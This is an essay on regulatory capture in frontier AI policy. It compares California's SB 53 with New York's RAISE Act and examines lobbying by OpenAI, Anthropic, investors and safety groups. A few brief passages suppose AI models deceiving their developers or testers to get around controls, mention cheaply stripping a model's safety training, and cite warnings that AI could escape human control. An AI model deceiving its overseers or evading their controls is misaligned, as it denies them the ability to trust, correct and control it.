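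Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model on matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their tests for catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must explain how the developer identifies dangerous abilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of models it uses only internally.

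Some other provisions differ, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
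| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a list of major owners |

The main opening for capture is that the developer writes its own framework. The developer can weaken a promise by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the state can fine a large developer for breaking its framework or making misleading statements about it. California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual independent audits. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators.

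The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Under SB 53, a developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified because nobody was hurt, though it could have if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. California will publish an anonymous annual summary of incident reports from 2027, and New York will from 2028, but neither state will publish individual reports.

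New York's law started out stricter. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original version required annual safety reviews and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes gave developers lower fines, but also clearer duties that largely match California's, so the changes alone don't prove capture.

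New York's new office can write further reporting requirements, so it has more discretion than the table indicates, but it may not have the staff to use that discretion well. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the first appointment on September 21, just over three months before the law takes effect. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the state attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17.

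### When a threshold goes out of date

Both laws depend on fixed numbers, but AI costs and abilities change every year. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $140 million today will cost $35 million in four years. The law would then reach much smaller developers, whose models might be far behind the frontier.

The computing threshold can also miss dangerous models. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. In two years, a developer could match today's 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model with a quarter of the computing, and neither law would cover the new model. A model can also gain ability after release by using more computing on each answer, which the threshold doesn't count.

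The revenue threshold leaves a different gap, because a company that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on training but sells nothing isn't a large developer under either law. New York's original bill, which counted spending on computing instead of revenue, would have covered it.

Market leaders would benefit from a lower revenue threshold, and their challengers from a higher one. Developers with unusually efficient methods have reason to defend the computing threshold, since it lets them build capable models without being covered by the rules. Each side can make a respectable safety argument, so lawmakers should ask which existing and planned models a change would bring under the rules or exempt.

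SB 53 deals with this sensibly. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Only the legislature can change the numbers in the definitions. Companies can lobby the department every year, but if legislators reject its advice, outsiders can ask why. The disadvantage is that a dangerous kind of model could remain exempt until legislators act. The law states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

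### Limits on open-weight models

Limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download, would spare companies that sell closed models from competing with free ones. Businesses would also lose an alternative if their supplier raised its prices, and independent researchers would have fewer models whose inner workings they could study.

Supporters of open models have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them, and investors fund startups that build on them for free. Warning that limits on open models would create a monopoly can serve those interests, just as warning that open models will help terrorists can serve companies that sell closed ones.

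An open model cannot be recalled, and its safeguards are easy to remove. In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer of a closed model can suspend suspicious users and fix a flaw for everyone at once, although thieves may steal the model and users may trick it.

The danger of an open model also depends on what people can already get elsewhere. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open models and recommended monitoring the risks. Models have become much more capable since then, so that conclusion needs fresh evidence. The best open-weight models now come from China, and a limit on American releases would leave those models available and could increase Americans' reliance on them.

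SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't ban them from publishing those weights. It also excludes risks from information that people can easily find in sources other than AI models, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a competitor's model.

A limit would be harder to abuse if officials gave open and closed models the same tests and demanded a larger safety margin only where it mattered that an open model can't be recalled. Outsiders could then check whether officials had blocked an open model for an ability they tolerated in closed ones. The state could pay for small developers' tests. Officials could also ask a developer to offer a model online for a few months before publishing the weights, which would reveal some problems while the developer could still withdraw it.

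### Liability and insurance

Dickinson, a law professor, wants legislators to avoid capture by writing fewer rules for particular technologies. General laws on negligence, fraud and contracts apply to every industry, so no single industry can easily shape them in its favor. Dickinson also argues that legislators know too little about a new technology to regulate it well, and that rules based on their early guesses tend to stay in force after the facts change.

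The argument is strongest for harms that are common and not too large, such as defamation by a chatbot, because courts can learn from one case and improve on it in the next. It is much weaker if the first case is a catastrophe. Judges don't know more about AI than legislators do, but they have the advantage of ruling after the facts are known.

Insurance could encourage caution before any harm occurs. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of having to pay $500 million in damages. An insurer would have to charge at least $10 million a year to cover that risk. If better security would halve the chance, the insurer could take up to $5 million off the premium. It would also have a reason to inspect the security, because it could lose money if it misjudged the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds "considerable potential" for insurers to regulate frontier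 AI in this way.

Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to study, so they can't calculate the risk precisely. They also cap payouts, so the largest losses may remain uninsured. If the government made insurance compulsory, insurers would in effect license developers, and a small developer that no insurer would cover would have to close.

Companies can also lobby to limit liability. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total compensation for a nuclear accident at $560 million, most of it from the government. Supporters argued, plausibly, that nobody would build reactors without the cap. Congress has since raised the limit, but the law shows that liability deserves its low score for openness to capture only while legislators leave it largely intact.

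### Which safeguards work

Metcalf also reviews proposed remedies for capture and finds them insufficient or underdeveloped, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. One is Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's plan, *Regulatory Markets*, in which the government licenses private regulators. Private regulators won't help much if companies have captured the government that licenses them.

Wei and colleagues recommend more ordinary safeguards, including independent funding, ethics rules and better access for civil society. Research on other industries gives some idea of how well these work.

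**Independent funding.** Gujarat's experiment is the best evidence for cutting the financial tie between a company and its inspector, although it changed several other things at once. New York is doing something similar. Large developers must pay a share of the state's new office's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, but they don't choose its staff.

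Compulsory fees don't guarantee independence if companies can choose their regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders could switch between federal regulators that depended on fees for their income. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, which failed the next year, supplied more than a tenth of that office's income. Congress abolished the office in 2010. California's SB 813, which would let AI developers choose their certifier, carries the same risk.

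**Published comments and contacts.** Federal agencies usually invite written comments on a proposed rule and publish them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI to see whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Among comments of equal length, those from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and those from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

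This is evidence against one kind of capture, but citations are an imperfect measure of influence. Without citing anything, a company can give officials information that nobody else has by describing its own unpublished tests. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. Businesses were not the main source of self-citation. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55 percent of it, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

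Comments may also matter less than private meetings. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies referred to comments, they made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. After 2010, financial regulators published logs of their meetings about the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec found that most early comments came from ordinary people, while most meetings were with banks and their representatives. Publishing the logs didn't stop the meetings, but it let outsiders see the imbalance.

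Incident reports are harder to make public because they may describe security flaws. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states share them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A captured agency would find it harder to ignore a serious report if officials in other states had also read it.

**Limits on changing sides.** Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But the hope of a job doesn't always make officials lenient. In 2015 Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the agency had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill.

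A long ban on moves between AI developers and their regulator could leave the regulator without experts, since many of them work for developers. It makes more sense to bar officials from decisions about a recent or likely future employer, make them disclose job negotiations, and require a waiting period before they lobby their old agency.

**Public advocates.** Many states pay an office to represent consumers when an electric company asks to raise its rates. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators in states with such advocates allowed utilities lower profits and set rates more favorable to households. States that create these offices may already be friendlier to consumers, so the advocates may not explain the whole difference. An AI advocate would also have a harder job, because confidential tests are harder to get and interpret than electric bills, and because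 it would have to weigh users who want cheap, powerful models against people those models might harm.

**Expiry dates.** An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a law. Colorado passed the first general law of this kind for state agencies in 1976, and about 35 states followed within five years. About a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews were expensive and closed few agencies. Expiry dates also invite rent extraction whenever a favorable law comes up for renewal. They suit antitrust exemptions and liability shields, because the public is safer if legislators do nothing and these lapse. They suit safety duties less well, because a company could escape a duty by delaying its renewal.

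### When a rule is too hard to capture

Lawmakers can also protect a rule from capture so thoroughly that it no longer prevents much harm. A ban on hiring from industry can leave an agency unable to understand the tests it reads. A fixed threshold leaves officials no discretion for companies to influence, but it also stops them from acting on a dangerous model just below it. If every change requires months of public comments, a developer may release another model before the agency has finished responding to the last one. A weak rule can also do harm. In the game analyzed in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, one applied to the wrong company made the final product less safe than no rule at all.

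The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Officials and courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, and companies would have lobbied over the answer. The final law drops the ban, so companies have one less rule to capture. But if a developer reports that its new model is dangerous and its own framework permits the release, neither New York's disclosure law nor California's gives the state a way to stop the release.

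Moss and Carpenter's formula, benefits minus costs minus the value lost to capture, can help compare proposals. Suppose a licensing law would prevent harm worth 20, cost 8 and lose 5 to capture, for a net gain of 7. A disclosure law that prevents harm worth 4, costs 1 and loses nothing to capture would gain only 3. The licensing law would be better for the public, even though companies had partly captured it. If it lost 10 to capture instead of 5, its net gain would fall to 2, and the disclosure law would be better.

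## How to tell sincere from opportunistic advocacy

Legislators can compare laws this way without knowing why anyone supports them. But the estimates they use, such as how much harm a license would prevent, often come from people with a stake in the answer. Legislators can't check every estimate themselves, so they also have to decide whom to believe.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker wants a somewhat different outcome than the listener does. Suppose a danger is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. Officials want a rule exactly as strict as the danger requires, while an expert who knows the true number wants a rule 10 points stricter. If officials believed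 whatever number she gave, she would add 10 to the true one. They would expect that and subtract 10, so she would add more, and officials could not believe any exact number she gave.

At best, the expert can credibly tell officials only whether the danger is above or below 30. If she says "below," they set the rule at 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30. If she says "above," they set it at 65, the middle of the range from 30 to 100. When the danger is exactly 30, she wants a rule of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. She prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when it is higher, so she has no reason to lie. Officials could learn nothing from what she said if she wanted a rule 25 or more points stricter than they did, nor from an investor who always wanted one 25 points looser.

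Advocates' actions can reveal more than their statements. In 1973 Michael Spence explained how a degree could help employers recognize able workers even if the course taught them nothing. Suppose a degree brings extra pay worth $100,000, and the effort of earning it costs a quick student $60,000 and a slow one $150,000. Only the quick student gains by getting the degree. If it cost both of them $60,000, both would get it and employers couldn't tell them apart. A costly signal therefore works only if imitating it would cost an impostor more than the impostor would gain.

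A company can send such a signal by supporting a rule that hurts it. The rule may cost a sincere company and an opportunist $30 million each, but the sincere company also gets the protection it wanted. The signal doesn't work if the rule costs rivals so much more that the company profits, as in the earlier example of a market with 11 firms.

Suppose officials think a company is as likely to be sincere as opportunistic, and that 90 percent of sincere companies and 80 percent of opportunists would make a general call for regulation. Out of 100 companies of each kind, 90 sincere ones and 80 opportunists would make the call. Officials who hear a company make it should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is sincere only from 50 percent to 53 percent (90 out of 170).

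Now suppose the company supports a specific bill that would hurt it. Assume that 60 percent of sincere companies and 20 percent of opportunists would do this. Officials who saw a 50 percent chance that the company was sincere should raise their estimate to 75 percent (60 out of 80). If the company refuses to support the bill, they should lower it to 33 percent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often each kind of company does these things.

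People who accuse a company of opportunism often show that it did something an opportunist would do, such as lobbying against a rule, without asking how often a sincere company would do the same.

### Five tests and how they mislead

Officials can ask whether an advocate worried about AI before having a financial interest in it, since money can't have caused a worry that came first. But someone who worried early may later acquire a stake and start to exaggerate, and someone who began to worry only after joining an AI company may have learned something there that outsiders didn't know.

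Another test is whether the advocate's private and public positions match. Philip Morris failed it when it publicly criticized bills that it was privately supporting. Private documents can be misleading, though, because whoever leaks them or publishes them in a lawsuit usually picks the ones that help their case. A draft that a company sends to a legislator may also be an opening offer rather than the position it actually holds.

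The text of a proposal shows whether it would bind the advocate. A statement that AI needs regulation binds nobody, but a bill that sets a threshold, a duty and a fine may. A company can still pass this test easily by supporting a bill that requires only what it already does.

Advocates who keep supporting a rule after it starts to hurt their interests give better evidence of sincerity than those who only support it at the start. But an advocate may have a good reason to abandon a bill, such as an amendment that made it worse, and an advocate risks little by supporting a bill that is sure to fail.

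The last test is whether advocates act on their own warnings before anyone forces them to. A company that says thieves might steal its models should already be spending heavily on security. But acting alone is sometimes pointless. A fishing crew that sincerely wants a limit on catches may keep fishing until the limit applies to everyone, because other crews would take whatever fish it left. Restraint can also serve as advertising, as critics suspected when AI companies held back models they called dangerous.

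### What an accusation of capture has to prove

A company can be insincere without capturing regulation, because Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's standard for capture requires evidence of intent, action and effect. A company that sincerely but wrongly believes the rule it favors is good for the public doesn't meet this standard either, although the public may be just as badly off as under capture.

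Many people who allege regulatory capture show only that a policy matches what an industry wanted. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, point out that such a match has other possible explanations. For example, the industry's interest may coincide with the public's.

The standard may be too demanding to use often. The editors concede in a footnote that probably no case meets it without controversy, as Wallach notes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book. They thought the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s came closest.

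Using the legislature's intent as a benchmark, as ProMarket describes, would make the public interest less open to dispute, since courts already judge whether agencies follow the law. This would help with a future AI agency, but it helps less today because most AI lobbying is about what the law should be.

### OpenAI in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the United States Senate to license powerful AI models. The following month, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported on documents about the AI Act that *TIME* had obtained from the European Commission. The Act is a European Union law that puts strict duties, including transparency and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems.

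In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper in which it argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself. The company asked them to drop an amendment covering systems whose output people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check.

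The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption much like the one OpenAI had wanted. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its comments, and that the law and the technology had changed a lot since.

The mismatch between OpenAI's public and private positions is smaller than it appears. OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified, so the company could have changed its mind. It is also consistent to want a license for future models that might help build weapons but no special duties for GPT-3, which was much weaker. OpenAI also asked for permission to make urgent safety fixes without a long official review, and this could benefit the public.

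Altman's conduct in May 2023 is harder to excuse. That month he asked Congress to require licenses, but he also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He soon withdrew the remark. A sincere supporter of regulation can object to a bad law, but Altman's general support for regulation did not extend to a law that would be costly for OpenAI. According to Perrigo, a Commission source also said OpenAI's staff never explained in the 2022 meeting what good regulation would look like.

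The documents meet part of Carpenter's standard by showing what OpenAI wanted and what it did to get it. They don't show how much OpenAI changed the law, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing. It also isn't obvious that the public would have been better off if the law had treated every text generator as high-risk.

### The letters on California's SB 1047

OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047. The bill would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a safety plan, and would have let the state sue them if the model caused a catastrophe. In August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government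 should regulate frontier models instead.

Many people who sincerely want regulation prefer a single national law. But Congress was not close to passing one, and the federal bills that OpenAI endorsed that summer supported research, education and a government safety institute without requiring anyone to get a license. Wiener also pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving away. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was actually proposed.

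Meta and Google also opposed the bill. They had asked for licenses less prominently than Altman had, so their opposition is weaker evidence of whether they meant what they said.

Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his company xAI, which was young and had a smaller safety staff than its rivals. He seems to have acted against his own interest, which suggests sincerity. But he was also suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed a burden on it. xAI later sued to overturn Colorado's AI law, but by September 2026 Musk was calling for more government oversight.

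Anthropic's two letters on SB 1047 are mixed evidence of its sincerity. It first asked legislators to drop a planned agency and limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred, changes an opportunist would also have wanted. After legislators mostly agreed, Anthropic wrote again to say the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. An opportunist would have had less reason to send this second letter, which gave Governor Newsom an argument for signing a bill that most of the industry wanted him to veto. Still, such cautious support is weaker evidence of sincerity than the 60-to-20 split in the example.

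Anthropic gave clearer support to SB 53, the disclosure law that California passed the next year. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* cites a Bloomberg report that no other major AI company publicly backed the bill, and that OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it." But Anthropic already published most of what the law requires. Suppose 70 percent of sincere companies in its position would have supported the law, and 50 percent of opportunistic ones. Then someone who had thought Anthropic 50 percent likely to be sincere should raise that estimate to only 58 percent.

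### The founders' emails

Altman's concern about AI came before OpenAI. In early 2015, months before the company existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that governments should regulate it. In a private email to Musk that May, which later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman wrote that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. He added that their project would "aggressively support all regulation."

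An opportunist would have had little reason to fake concern about AI in a private email to a future partner, although Altman wanted Musk's help and Musk was known to fear AI. The email also shows that Altman wanted to beat Google from the beginning. Both motives were probably real, and knowing which came first doesn't show which was stronger by 2024, when OpenAI had billions of dollars in revenue and opposed SB 1047.

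Another email shows a gap between what OpenAI's founders said in public and in private. When they announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Weeks later Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to the other founders that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as they got closer to building powerful AI. He thought openness was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruiting. Musk replied, "Yup." Sutskever may have wanted secrecy for safety, but recruits who joined because of the promised openness didn't know that the founders expected to drop it.

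OpenAI's founders had trouble reading one another's motives too. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk they feared that his plan for a new company would give him complete control over the most powerful AI. They also asked Altman whether building such AI was really his main motivation and how it fit with his political goals. They had worked with both men for nearly two years, which gave them far more evidence than any senator will have.

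OpenAI and Musk each released or cited the emails that helped their side of the case, so the public has seen a biased selection. The founders did write these emails, but such a selection is poor evidence of what they usually thought.

### Anthropic's changed commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that stopping would help nobody if competitors kept racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay a model if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

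A sincere company might reason like the fishing crew and change its policy. An opportunist would also drop the promise once it threatened to become expensive, so the change alone doesn't show whether a company is sincere. In Anthropic's favor, the company had already warned in a 2024 version of the policy that it might lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor got ahead. But customers and recruits had heard mainly about the promise, and the exception took effect just as the promise was starting to matter. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

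In October someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared privately with a few congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's public framework from June would have let an agency act on a significant risk of catastrophe. "Imminent" is a much stricter standard, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon over the next year might pose a significant risk without posing an imminent one.

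Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked AI bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to rewrite part of it. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes a company known for safety that was suddenly on the defensive.

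Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that lawmakers had wanted to see the public framework written as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is still showing what it would accept. That seems right, since leaving out an idea that isn't ready is different from raising the bar for one that is already public. The draft is better evidence of a gap between Anthropic's private and public positions than the February change, which the company announced.

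On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety had organized and announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Its signers accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and say the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation." *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the February change among the center's charges, which makes the word "quietly" unfair in that case, though it fits the draft bill.

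Anthropic's usual answer to such charges is that it has to build frontier AI to influence how others build it. Amodei had made this argument in October, when Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked why anyone should trust the company after the leak. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Amodei called the strategy a "race to the top," in which responsible work by one leading developer raises the standard for the rest. His argument would be stronger if he could name a safeguard that rivals had adopted because of Anthropic. At least one possible example exists: OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own policies on dangerous abilities within months of Anthropic's. But competitive pressure can also lower standards, and Anthropic blamed its competitors' speed when it dropped its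 promise to pause.

Some of Anthropic's positions have also hurt the company. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that its views on safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action." The warning is weak evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, but the government had already acted against Anthropic twice. In September the company was skeptical of Senate talks that OpenAI favored. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared safety groups' worry that the industry would end up policing itself.

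On balance, the record fits the view that Anthropic's founders believe their warnings but give them less weight when the company's position in the race is at stake. Whatever the company intended, the record doesn't meet Carpenter's standard for capture of federal law, because Congress hasn't passed Anthropic's bill or anyone else's.

### Investors who oppose rules

People who say AI rules are unnecessary can gain from saying so. Marc Andreessen's firm owns shares in many AI startups. Andreessen disliked regulation long before ChatGPT, but he was already investing in technology then, so the order of events doesn't help separate his beliefs from his interests.

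David Sacks had a similar conflict while he worked at the White House. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that he still held stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI, though he had sold others. Sacks disputed the story, and many of the companies sell ordinary software that happens to use AI.

One test for investors who say they would accept a national standard is whether they can name a duty they would accept in it. This works better than asking whether a proposal binds its advocate, which is a poor test for someone who wants no rule. Leading the Future, the election group that Andreessen's firm helps fund, says it wants one national framework. If its backers supported a bill with audits and large fines, that would be good evidence that they object to having 50 sets of rules rather than to rules in general. If they opposed every bill that contained a duty, it would look like they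 only wanted to preempt state laws.

An investor could also send a costly signal by opposing a rule that would help his own companies. A shareholder in American developers who argues against banning their Chinese competitors is more believable about free markets than one who supports the ban.

Anthropic's defenders have interests too. Reid Hoffman, who called the company "one of the good guys" after Sacks attacked it, is a partner at an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic. Nolan notes that Hoffman disclosed this, which let readers take it into account.

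### Safety groups and the people who fund them

Researchers were already writing about the danger of AI catastrophe in the early 2000s, when hardly anyone would pay them to. Today a few wealthy donors support much of the field. The largest is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave the Center for AI Safety roughly $9 million in general support in 2022 and 2023.

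The main problem with this funding arises even when everyone is sincere. Donors who fear AI tend to hire people who share that fear, and people who stop believing in the danger tend to leave. If 50 groups with the same donor all say that AI could end humanity, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 50 independent opinions. Similarly, later speakers in the chemical example repeated earlier ones. Think tanks funded by AI companies or investors have the same problem.

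Some donors also have money in the companies. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has funded many safety groups, were early investors in Anthropic. Critics could suspect the groups they fund of helping Anthropic win favorable rules. The November statement counts against that suspicion, because groups that both men had supported attacked the company just as it was selling shares to the public. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the result as an acrimonious split with the movement that helped create the company.

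Some of the statement's signers have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models that compete with Anthropic's, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI for a nominal salary. Many other signers, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the mathematician Peter Scholze, have no obvious stake in any developer. Readers can check the statement's main factual claims without judging the signers' motives, because the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy are both public.

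Hendrycks also provides one of the clearest examples of a costly signal. The center's lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, and in 2024 opponents pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems and might have gained customers from the bill. He gave up his shares, which someone who backed the bill to make money from audits wouldn't have done.

### People who quit

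Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and he refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would let former employees keep their shares. Because he refused before he knew that, his refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said.

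Other people who left AI companies gave up less. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and had sold a company to Google ten years earlier. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, warning that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products," and joined Anthropic within weeks. Anthropic gained from his criticism, but someone who sincerely wanted to do safety research might have made the same move.

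People who quit in protest aren't a fair sample of those who know the technology, because employees who think the danger is exaggerated have no reason to resign over it. Even the greatest sacrifice proves only that a person believes what they say, so Kokotajlo's forecasts about AI still have to be checked against what happens.

### Two objections

The distinction between sincere and opportunistic advocacy is useful even when motives are mixed, because it can help officials predict what an advocate will do when safety and profit conflict. Nearly every advocate in these cases wanted both safety and money or influence, and a company contains thousands of people who want different things, but officials don't need to sort advocates into two groups. Suppose one company would accept a $50 million cost to prevent a certain danger and another would accept only $5 million. Both would support a rule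 that cost them $2 million, but only the first would support one that cost $20 million.

This also explains why the same company can look sincere in one case and opportunistic in another. Anthropic accepted losing government contracts but not the risk of falling behind in the AI race. Legislators most need to know about that difference, and a single judgment of the company's character would hide it.

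The other objection, that a suspect motive doesn't make a claim false, is correct, and accusers often forget it. Wallach observes that someone who alleges capture can avoid showing why a policy is bad by dismissing anyone who defends it as a tool of special interests. Both Sacks's attack on Anthropic and an attack on Sacks for his investments can work this way.

Motive matters only when a listener has to take someone's word. Anthropic's reasons for reporting a software flaw are irrelevant if others can confirm the flaw. But if the company says that an unreleased model tried to deceive its testers, and nobody outside can repeat the test, listeners have to rely mostly on the company's honesty. When a motive is suspect, the sensible response is to ask for evidence that others can check. That evidence is still needed when the motive is good, because sincere people have been wrong about many dangers.

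### Which decisions depend on motive

A legislator can judge a bill with fixed duties and an independent enforcer from its text alone. If it covers the right companies, requires tests that matter and sets fines large enough for those companies to notice, it will work the same way whatever its sponsor's motives. Legislators can likewise judge a proposed threshold by which companies it would include. They can check Amodei's argument that Anthropic's proposals spare small competitors, for instance, against the wording of those proposals. The sponsor's interests can still suggest which clauses to read more carefully.

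Motive matters more when a decision leaves something to a company's later judgment. Officials rely on how companies will behave when nobody is watching if they accept a voluntary pledge, let a company decide whether its new model is "materially more capable," allow competitors to meet in private about a slowdown, or base a rule on test results that outsiders can't repeat. People deciding whether to work for a company, donate to a group or appoint someone to a regulator's board also have to judge character, because no document can specify everything the company, group or appointee will do.

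An investigation of past capture also needs evidence of motive, because Carpenter's standard includes intent, but repairing a bad rule does not. New York, for example, could require its hiring audits to use real applicants' data without first finding out whether employers had lobbied for the loophole or legislators had made a mistake.

Officials can often write better rules instead of trying to judge motives. For example, they could turn a promise to pause into a legal duty to stop when a model fails a specified test, with an outside evaluator to run the test and a court to hear appeals. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause in February because no one else had the power to enforce it.
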